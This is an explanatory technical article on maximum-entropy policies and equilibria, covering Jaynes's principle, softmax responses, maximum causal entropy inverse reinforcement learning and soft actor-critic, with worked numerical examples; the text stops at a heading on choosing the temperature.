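# Maximum-entropy solutions of games and their use as training targets for learned policies

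## What does it mean to choose a policy or an equilibrium by maximum entropy?

A maximum-entropy solution of a game or decision problem is a way of acting that is as random as the constraints allow, with entropy as the measure of randomness. Payoffs alone often don't determine what to do, because several actions may earn the same and a game may have many outcomes that no player has a reason to leave. One remedy is to pick the most random candidate. Another is to add entropy to the payoff, which replaces the original problem with a smoother one that has a somewhat different answer. Economists use the second method to describe how people play games, and engineers use it to train programs for Stratego and Diplomacy and to adjust language models.

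### Decision processes, games and equilibria

A Markov decision process is the standard model of one decision maker acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor usually shrinks rewards that arrive later. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

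Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a slippery corridor with three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Reaching the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and the discount factor is 0.9. If V is the value of standing in the middle cell and stepping right, then V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.98. The best policy is deterministic and moves right everywhere. Any single decision maker in a Markov decision process like this one has an optimal deterministic policy, because expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities and so some single action attains the maximum. When two actions tie for the maximum, every mixture of them is also optimal.

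In a normal-form game, several players each choose one action at the same time, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choice. A policy here assigns a probability to each action, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Some games have an equilibrium only if players randomize. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins it if they differ. Whichever pair they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time.

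Chicken has the opposite trouble, too many equilibria. Two drivers head towards each other and each either stays on course or swerves. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, use these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

| | Stay | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If one driver stays and the other swerves, neither gains by changing alone, because the first would drop from 4 to 3 and the second from 1 to 0. That gives two Nash equilibria, one favouring each driver. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could stay and earn 4 instead of 3. The third equilibrium is mixed. If the other driver stays with probability p, staying earns 4(1 − p) and swerving earns p + 3(1 − p), and the two are equal when p = 1/2. So each driver stays half the time and earns 2 on average,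 and they crash in one game out of four.

The drivers can do better if something coordinates them. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and privately tells one driver to stay and the other to swerve. The driver told to stay knows that the other will swerve, so it earns 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. The driver told to swerve earns 1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. Both obey, nobody crashes, and each earns 2.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over everyone's actions in which each player, told only its own action, gains nothing by disobeying. A traffic light works the same way. *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) defines a Nash equilibrium as the special case in which the players draw their actions independently. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the joint probabilities, so any mixture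 of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and Chicken has infinitely many.

### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the options a. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy log 2, about 0.69, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy of about 0.33. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log k, when k options are equally likely.

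Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)). It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The order matters. The divergence is about 0.37 when q is the biased coin and p is the fair one, and about 0.51 when they are swapped. It is infinite if q gives any probability to an option that p rules out.

Claude Shannon introduced this entropy into communication theory in 1948. Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts how the physicist Edwin Jaynes read Shannon's work as a graduate student and saw in it a general method of inference. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the largest entropy among all those that fit what one knows. He called that estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

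His best-known illustration is a die. Someone throws it 10,000 times and records only the average, 4.5 spots, where a fair die would give about 3.5. Infinitely many distributions have that average. Lecture slides from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, list the one with the most entropy, which gives the faces from one to six the probabilities 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Each is about 1.45 times the one before. This constant ratio follows from the general solution in *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968). When the known facts are averages of some quantities, the maximum-entropy probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those quantities.

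Jaynes preferred this distribution to the others that fit because he wanted consistency. Two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and maximizing entropy gives them only one choice. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second reason, based on a game. A forecaster announces probabilities for the next throw and incurs a log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability announced for the face that comes up. An adversary chooses the die's true distribution, subject only to the average of 4.5. The logarithms of the maximum-entropy probabilities rise linearly with the number of spots, so a forecaster who announces them expects the same loss whatever the adversary chooses. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss when the adversary picks the maximum-entropy distribution.

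This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't ensure that a real die behaves this way. Jaynes also acknowledged a gap in the principle for continuous quantities, where the answer depends on the scale of measurement. For example, spreading belief evenly over a cube's possible side lengths differs from spreading it evenly over its possible volumes. Policies raise a similar difficulty, discussed below.

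### From selecting a solution to changing it

Jaynes's principle uses entropy to choose among the solutions that some other condition admits. In the die example, that condition was an average. In a decision problem it can be that the policy is optimal, and in a game it can be that the joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium, as in the work of Ortiz and colleagues. Entropy is strictly concave, so if the admissible set contains every mixture of its members, at most one member can have the maximum entropy.

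Using entropy as a bonus is a different operation. Let u(a) be the payoff of action a. The decision maker now looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) u(a) + τ H(π),

where the temperature τ > 0 is the weight on randomness. Economists often write λ for 1/τ. No separate condition of optimality remains, and the policy may give up some payoff for more entropy.

The solution follows from a short piece of algebra, close to the argument of Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Define a candidate policy p by

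p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(u(b)/τ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(a) = τ log p(a) + τ log Z. Put this in place of u(a) in the objective, and for every policy π

Σ π(a) u(a) + τ H(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖p).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = p. So p is the unique best policy, and the maximum of the objective is τ log Σ exp(u/τ), called the log-sum-exp. The policy p is the softmax, or logit, response to the payoffs.

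If three actions have payoffs 1, 0 and 0 and τ = 1, their weights are e, 1 and 1, and their probabilities are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The expected payoff is 0.58 and the entropy is 0.98. Before rounding, these add up to log(e + 2), or about 1.55, which is the maximum of the objective. At τ = 0.25 the probabilities are about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, the expected payoff rises to 0.965, and the maximum of the objective falls to 1.01. The policy depends only on the ratio of payoff to temperature, so doubling every payoff has the same effect on it as halving τ, and a temperature means little unless the scale of the payoffs is known.

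Every action, however bad, keeps some probability, because the slope of the entropy function becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The policy also changes smoothly as the payoffs change. If two actions have payoffs of 1 and 0.99, a strict maximiser always takes the first, and switches entirely to the second if the payoffs are swapped. With the same swap, a softmax policy at τ = 1 lowers the first action's probability only from 50.2% to 49.8%.

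The log-sum-exp lies between the largest payoff and the largest payoff plus τ log k for k actions, a bound that *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) states along with the softmax formula. The excess over the largest payoff can mislead anyone reading training curves. Garrido-Merchán takes payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0 and lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.1. The policy's expected payoff rises from 0.66 to almost 1, but the maximum of the objective drops from 1.68 to just over 1 because the entropy bonus almost disappears.

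The difference between the selector and the bonus is clearest when actions tie. With payoffs 1, 1 and 0, a selector restricted to optimal policies chooses each of the first two actions with probability 0.5 and never takes the third. The bonus at τ = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. As τ falls towards zero, the third action's probability also falls to zero, and the policy approaches the one the selector chooses.

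Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding results for Markov decision processes in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. At any positive temperature τ, exactly one policy is optimal for the regularised objective, but it is suboptimal for the original reward. With finitely many states and actions, this policy converges as τ goes to zero, provided that some policy optimal for the original reward has a finite penalty. The limit is the policy with the smallest penalty among those optimal for the original reward.

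When decisions are sequential, the maximum-entropy policy can favor one of two equally good moves in the limit of zero temperature. Suppose two opening moves tie, and the first leads to a choice between two equally good moves while the second ends the episode. Without discounting, the limit gives the first move a probability of 2/3, because it makes all three complete paths equally likely. Jhaveri and colleagues recover an even split at each state by using one temperature to estimate values and another to choose actions, and taking the estimation temperature to zero faster.

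### Pulling towards a reference policy

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for deviating from the uniform policy, which gives each of k actions probability 1/k. Substituting 1/k into the definition of KL divergence gives KL(π‖uniform) = log k − H(π). Since log k is constant, maximising payoff plus τH(π) gives the same policy as maximising payoff minus τKL(π‖uniform).

Nothing requires the comparison to be with the uniform policy. Let ρ be any reference policy, perhaps one that copies human play, and maximise Σ π(a) u(a) − τ KL(π‖ρ). The same algebra, with ρ(a) as an extra factor, gives

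π(a) proportional to ρ(a) exp(u(a)/τ),

and a maximum of τ log Σ ρ(a) exp(u(a)/τ). Papers use several names for ρ, among them anchor, magnet and, in *Soft Q(λ)* (2026), default policy. Dymetman traces the formula through control theory, reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning of language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

If the payoffs are 1, 0 and 0 as before, and the reference policy ρ gives the three actions probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the regularised policy at τ = 1 is about 0.23, 0.68 and 0.09. It still mostly chooses the second action, which is the most likely under ρ but has a payoff of 0. At τ = 0.25, the first action has probability 0.86. At low temperatures the payoffs outweigh the reference policy, but an action with zero probability under ρ stays at zero at every temperature, whatever its payoff.

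The choice of reference policy also addresses the policy version of Jaynes's difficulty. With two actions that have payoffs of 1 and 0, the softmax at τ = 1 chooses the better one 73% of the time. If the worse action is listed twice under different names, this falls to 58%, although the available choices are the same. A reference policy that assigns 1/2 to the better action and 1/4 to each copy of the worse one restores the 73%. Plain entropy assumes that the actions as listed deserve equal treatment, and a reference policy makes that assumption explicit and adjustable.

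In a game, u(a) depends on what the other players do. A soft equilibrium is a profile in which every player gives a softmax response to the others. Engineers may prefer to train a learner towards such a regularised solution because it changes smoothly with the payoffs, whereas the unregularised game may have several equilibria, or one that learning cycles around without reaching. If the reference policy is well chosen, the penalty also keeps the learner near behaviour that already works, such as human players' conventions.

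## How did maximum-entropy policies arise from inferring rewards from behaviour?

The softmax policy computes action probabilities from known payoffs. Much of the early work on such policies for sequential decisions did the reverse, inferring payoffs from observed actions. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, the task of finding a reward function that explains how someone acts. For example, an observer might know the roads and see a driver's routes, or know the physics and see a pilot's control movements, but not know what the driver or pilot is trying to achieve.

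Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000 with two uses in mind, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One was to model how people and animals learn. The other was to supply artificial agents with a reward for tasks where one is hard to specify, such as scrambling an egg. An engineer could instead train a program to copy the demonstrated actions directly, but copying gives little guidance in situations the demonstrations never covered, where a reward can still rank the options.

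### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

If every state has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Many less trivial rewards are also consistent with a given behaviour.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found a partial workaround for this in 2004. They described each state by numerical features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f, with unknown weights θ. A policy's expected reward then depends only on its expected feature totals, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

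But many policies can have the same totals. Suppose a commuter has three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of motorway, and averages 1.2 motorway miles a trip. The commuter could get that average by taking the one-mile route 80% of the time and the two-mile route 20%, or by taking the zero-mile route 40% of the time and the two-mile route 60%. A strict maximiser would always take the two-mile route if they liked motorways and the zero-mile route if they disliked them, so they would not average 1.2 in either case.

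Some earlier work chose the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that often no reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. This happens, for instance, when the demonstrator makes mistakes or the model leaves out part of the situation.

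### A distribution over whole paths

Ziebart and colleagues applied Jaynes's principle to complete paths. Let ζ be a path, f(ζ) its feature totals and f̃ the average totals in the demonstrations. Among all distributions P over paths with

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃,

they choose the one with the largest entropy. To find it, attach a multiplier to each constraint: θ for the features and μ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

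−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The multipliers θ came in only to enforce the constraints, but the result is a softmax over paths at temperature 1, with θ·f(ζ) as the payoff. So θ can serve as the inferred reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

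The same weights maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the observed features minus the features that the model expects. For the commuter, start at θ = 0, where all three routes are equally likely and the expected distance on motorways is 1 mile. The gradient is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so θ should rise. The climb ends at θ of about 0.30, where the probabilities are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44 and the expected distance is 1.2 miles. The all-zero reward has also stopped explaining everything, because it now predicts equal use of the three routes.

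Listing all the paths in a large network is impractical because their number grows exponentially with length. The 2008 algorithm instead works backwards from the end, summing the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each state under the model, which is enough to calculate the gradient.

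### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to learn what drivers look for in a route. They collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving by 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a deterministic decision process, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They described each path by 22 features, which measured the miles driven on each class of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind.

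The records contained about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Each model had to predict a route from its origin and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
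| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action-based model is also a softmax, but it works at each junction, giving each road a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward of the best route that starts with it. The path model did better on every measure, and the paper reports the improvements as statistically significant at the 1% level. The gain in predicted routes over the action-based model is small, 52.98% against 50.37%. The difference in log probability is larger in practical terms, since the path model gives a typical route nearly three times the probability if the logarithms are natural. It is unclear which trips these log probabilities describe, because the paper's text mentions the training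 set and the table's caption mentions withheld paths.

On average, the best model's predicted routes shared 78.79% of their distance with the actual routes, and the overlap was below 90% on almost half of the trips. Rawat and Rust write that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but the 78.79% figure measures average overlap, not the share of paths predicted correctly.

The two softmax models can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Route 3 branches off at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 share a road and divide later. The action-based model splits its probability evenly at each junction, so route 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the way back from B to A, the junctions come in a different order, so the probabilities change even though the routes are the same. Researchers who work on sequence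 models call this label bias. It can make the route with the highest reward less likely than a worse one that passes fewer junctions. The path model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

Counting whole paths also has a drawback. If routes 1 and 2 differ only by a side street, a driver may think of them as one route. Giving each a full share then causes the same problem as listing an action twice under different names.

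### When outcomes are random

On a road map, a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road. In many other problems the same action can have several outcomes. For these cases the 2008 paper used an approximation, which multiplies the weight of each path by the probabilities of the chance events along it:

P(ζ) proportional to exp(θ·f(ζ)) × Π P(s′|s, a).

The formula can favour an option with a lower expected reward. For example, one option might give a certain reward of 1, while the other is a gamble that gives +3 or −3 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0. The certain reward has a weight of e, about 2.72. The gamble's two outcomes have a combined weight of (e³ + e⁻³)/2, about 10.07. The formula therefore assigns the gamble a probability of 10.07/12.79, or about 0.79.

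The formula also makes winning about 400 times as likely as losing, although the coin is fair. Gleave and Toyer explain that moving the chance factor inside the exponential turns it into a penalty, here log 2, and that accepting this penalty amounts to choosing the favourable outcome. If the prize is large enough, the penalty hardly matters. Changing the temperature doesn't fix this. Whatever positive number multiplies the three payoffs, the gamble's probability never falls below about 0.49, so the formula cannot describe someone who usually turns the gamble down.

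Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the path model. They derive its formula without the approximation and show that it gives the path distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the environment's own dynamics, among those that match the observed features. They also found that the published algorithms computed the gradient only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and that an exact algorithm learned rewards better in their experiments. However, the exact derivation only penalises departures from the dynamics and does not rule them out, so the odds of the coin can still shift and the 0.79 is unchanged.

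### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman recursion

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed which randomness counts. The entropy of a whole path has two parts, the uncertainty about what the agent will do and the uncertainty about what the environment will do in response. Maximising their sum favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy includes only the agent's part:

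H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

Each action depends only on what the agent has seen by then, never on later states. The task is to maximise this quantity while matching the expected features, with the transition probabilities held fixed. Write r(s, a) for the reward θ·f(s, a). The solution comes from working backwards from the last step, T:

1. At step T, set Q(s, a) = r(s, a) for every state and action.
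2. Compute the value of each state as V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions.
3. Move one step earlier and set Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), where V comes from the step just completed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start. At every step, the policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This is the soft Bellman recursion. Replacing the log-sum-exp in step 2 with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy. In discounted problems, the discount factor multiplies the sum in step 3.

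Q is (3 − 3)/2 = 0 for the gamble and 1 for the sure payment, so the probability of gambling is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The causal model averages over the coin toss before taking exponentials, whereas the path model takes exponentials first, which gives the gamble a value of log 10.07, or about 2.3.

The recursion also adds value for having choices later. Suppose that stopping gives a reward of 1, while continuing leads with equal probability to a dead end worth 0 or to a state with two actions worth 2 each. Both options give an average reward of 1. But the state with two actions has a soft value of log(2e²), or about 2.69, so Q for continuing is about 1.35, and the policy continues with probability 0.59.

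The weights θ are fitted using the same gradient as before, observed minus expected features. Gleave and Toyer show that matching features in this way is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Maximising likelihood doesn't require a linear reward, so a neural network can represent the reward instead. The maximum-entropy argument no longer applies to neural-network rewards, but Gleave and Toyer report that they work well in practice.

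Ziebart and colleagues also extended the forecasting game that justified Jaynes's choice for the die. In their version, the forecaster predicts each action in turn during the episode, again under log loss, and the adversary chooses the demonstrator's true policy, which must match the observed feature averages. They proved that forecasting with the maximum-causal-entropy policy gives the smallest worst-case loss.

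The recursion explains the result. The loss at each step is V(s) − Q(s, a), and Q is the reward plus the expected value of the next state. Over a whole episode the later values cancel, which leaves

expected total loss = E[V(S₁)] − θ·f̃.

Every policy the adversary can choose has the same feature averages f̃, so the adversary cannot raise this loss. As with the die, any other forecast does worse against the maximum-causal-entropy policy, because true probabilities minimise expected log loss. The theorem assumes known transition probabilities and exact feature averages. Its guarantee is about predicting actions, and the recovered θ may still differ from what the demonstrator wanted.

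### The helicopter test

To test the method under random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues used a helicopter simulator with linearised, noisy physics. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They inferred one cost function from these imperfect flights with maximum causal entropy and another with the maximum-margin method. They then computed the best controller for each inferred cost and measured its performance under the true cost.

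The maximum-margin controller did poorly because no cost function makes the features of an optimal flight match those of the noisy demonstrations. The controller from the causal-entropy cost was always at least as good as the demonstrations and often better, which the paper attributes to the quadratic form of the cost. A learned controller can therefore outperform the demonstrator, because it recovers the goal without the demonstrator's noise.

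The experiment was limited to a simulator and one rival method, and the paper plots the costs without giving numerical values. The demonstrator was an optimal controller with noise added, which is close to what the causal-entropy model assumes, but human pilots may err in other ways.

### What choices can reveal

Economists had already derived the same equations in a different way. In 1987 John Rust extended a standard model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, which economists call dynamic discrete choice. In this model, people always take the action that is best for them, but their payoff from each action includes a shock, perhaps from a mood or an errand, that they know about and the observer does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then to the observer people's choices follow softmax probabilities, and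 the values satisfy the soft Bellman recursion. The temperature corresponds to the spread of the shocks.

The entropy bonus then equals the average private shock that people receive by choosing the action that suits them at the moment. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention a result by Matějka and McKay that derives softmax choice from the cost of gathering information, although only for a single decision. Since these explanations can imply the same probabilities, a good fit to the softmax does not show that people like to randomise.

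Even when the softmax is exactly right, choices reveal only differences between action values, since

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/τ.

Suppose a commuter turns left 73% of the time because the left-hand road leads to a café with a reward of 1. An observer could assign a reward of log 0.73 to turning left, log 0.27 to turning right and nothing to the café, which would fit the data perfectly. But if the café moves to the right-hand road, the true reward predicts that the commuter will turn left 27% of the time, while the observer's reward still predicts 73%.

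The café example is one case of a general ambiguity called potential shaping. For any function h of the state and any discount factor γ, adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the policy unchanged. The addition is harmless while the environment stays the same, but rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment may predict different behaviour in another.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one anchor action in every state. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the payoff from giving up the series to zero, which allowed them to infer the value of reading on and simulate different pricing policies. If the anchor is wrong, the model can fit every observed choice and still fail when conditions change. Another remedy is to observe the same person in two environments with sufficiently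 different dynamics, which determines the reward up to a constant. Some predictions about new conditions need neither remedy, because they are the same under every reward that fits the data.

### Are people softmax-rational?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. It compares models that assume perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality. Boltzmann rationality is the softmax over optimal values that the taxi study used as its action-based model. The strictest criterion requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

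By that criterion, the causal-entropy model is robust to a wrong temperature but to no other error. The Boltzmann model is no more robust, a result that also appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the inferred reward only needs the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model is much more robust. It works as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

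People who follow the causal-entropy model can violate this condition. If the reward for stopping is 1.1 instead of 1 in the example above, continuing becomes the worse option, but the policy still continues 56% of the time because continuing can lead to further choices. The model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

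These theorems require exact agreement and assume unlimited data. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question open. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the size of errors instead of requiring equality. It concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

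Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) support the same conclusion. They generated behaviour with several kinds of systematic bias, in random decision problems and in a driving task. When the learner knew the bias, some kinds of irrationality made the reward easier to infer. When it instead assumed Boltzmann rationality, the harm to its inferences was much larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because the distant one is beyond that range. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

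How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that someone who wants to imitate behaviour needs only a reward that helps to reproduce it, not the true one. The taxi study's model partly meets that standard, since it predicted routes better than the alternatives. The case for using such models to learn what people want is weaker, because a model can predict behaviour well with the wrong reward, and Skalse and Abate cite observable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models. Some researchers have responded by building particular biases into the model, and others by learning the behavioural model from data. Both approaches need information beyond people's choices, because a sufficiently flexible account of errors can explain the same actions with many different rewards.

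### From road maps to neural networks

The original algorithms needed a complete list of states and known transition probabilities. Guided cost learning (2016) replaced the hand-made features with a neural network and estimated the expected features from sampled paths. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2018) trains a classifier, one part of which serves as the reward, to tell demonstrated actions from the learner's own. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. A policy from an earlier adversarial method that did not separate out the reward failed completely, while an agent trained on the recovered reward developed a new way to crawl. The newer method is guaranteed to separate out the reward only when the dynamics are deterministic and the reward doesn't depend on the action.

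Route choice remains a major application. Researchers working with Google Maps data fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world application of the method.

Most recent work keeps the softmax demonstrator and changes other parts of the method. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alternates between updating a reward and a policy until the policy's sampled features match those of fraudsters. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from the 2008 path formula and its gradient, and *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses the version with chance factors. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement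 Learning* (2025) treats the reward for an action as a random quantity instead of a fixed number. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends causal entropy to large populations without discounting. The usual proof that the soft Bellman recursion converges does not apply in that setting, so the paper constructs another.

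Other work has reduced the computation needed for the estimates or made them more reliable. GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues, learns action values with one neural network and the expected value of the next state with another, then subtracts to obtain the reward. It needs no model of the transitions. Rawat and Rust describe its guarantee of reaching the global solution as the first for methods of its type, though the guarantee assumes that the networks can represent the true values. GLADIUS still needs an anchor action to resolve the ambiguity about rewards.

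*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes maximum-entropy inference as two loops with opposing objectives. The outer loop adjusts the reward to widen the gap between the demonstrator's return and the learner's. The inner loop trains the learner on that reward plus an entropy bonus, which narrows the gap. The inference therefore includes finding the maximum-entropy policy for a known reward, and running that step to completion after every change of reward takes a lot of computation. Guided cost learning takes only a few training steps after each change and corrects for the unfinished policy by reweighting its sampled paths.

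## How did the maximum-entropy policy become a training target?

When an engineer already knows the reward and does not have to infer it, the only task left is to find the maximum-entropy policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is also given, and an agent learns by trial and error without a model of the transitions. The agent is usually trained to find the policy with the highest expected reward. In 2017 and 2018, researchers mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, trained neural networks towards the maximum-entropy policy instead.

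### Soft Q-learning

The soft Bellman recursion needs a sum over all actions and an average over all next states. For a robot with continuous motor commands the sum becomes an integral, and the robot doesn't know the transition probabilities. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, replaced both with estimates from samples. In their method, soft Q-learning, a neural network stores the value estimates Q(s, a). The agent acts and records each state, action, reward r and next state s′. For each record it computes r + γV(s′), where

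V(s′) = τ log ∫ exp(Q(s′, a)/τ) da.

It estimates the integral from a few sampled actions, dividing each action's contribution by the probability density of drawing it. Gradient descent then reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′).

The agent also has to draw actions from the softmax policy, whose density is proportional to exp(Q/τ). This is hard in a continuous space, because knowing the relative density at each point doesn't tell you how to sample from the distribution. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore trained a second network that turns a state and random noise into an action. They trained it to make the distribution of its actions as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the softmax of the current Q.

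The goal was for the agent to learn every good way of doing a task. A robot that has learned many ways of moving forward is a better starting point for learning to run or bound than one that knows a single gait.

### Soft actor-critic

The successor method, soft actor-critic or SAC, appeared in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, revised it later that year. The actor is the policy network and the critic is the value network. Soft Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy, whereas SAC's critic estimates the value of the current one, including its future entropy:

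V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s)], with a drawn from π.

The actor then moves towards the softmax of these estimates. In each state, training reduces

KL(π(·|s) ‖ exp(Q(s, ·)/τ)/Z(s)).

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the regularised objective in that state, by the identity derived earlier for a single decision. The integral Z(s) doesn't depend on the policy, so training doesn't require computing it.

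The target moves during training, because improving the policy changes the critic's estimates, which in turn change the softmax. With finitely many actions and exact calculations, alternating between updating the critic and fitting the actor to the softmax converges to the policy that scores highest on the regularised objective among those the actor can represent. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks trained on samples. The actor is usually a Gaussian distribution, which has only one peak. If passing an obstacle on the left or on the right is equally good, the softmax has two peaks, and the Gaussian tends to fit only one of them.

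SAC learns from stored experience, so it can use each trial many times. On simulated control tasks, it performed as well as other methods on the easy tasks and much better on the hard ones. A four-legged robot, the Minitaur, learned to walk on flat ground with SAC in about two hours of real time. Without more training, it then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps. A robotic hand learned to turn a valve in three hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

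Haarnoja and colleagues credit the entropy bonus for the walking robot's robustness, but they didn't train the robot without the bonus for comparison. In the simulated benchmarks, the policy's randomness helped SAC learn, but they evaluated SAC using the policy's mean action instead of sampling actions.

### Choosing the temperature

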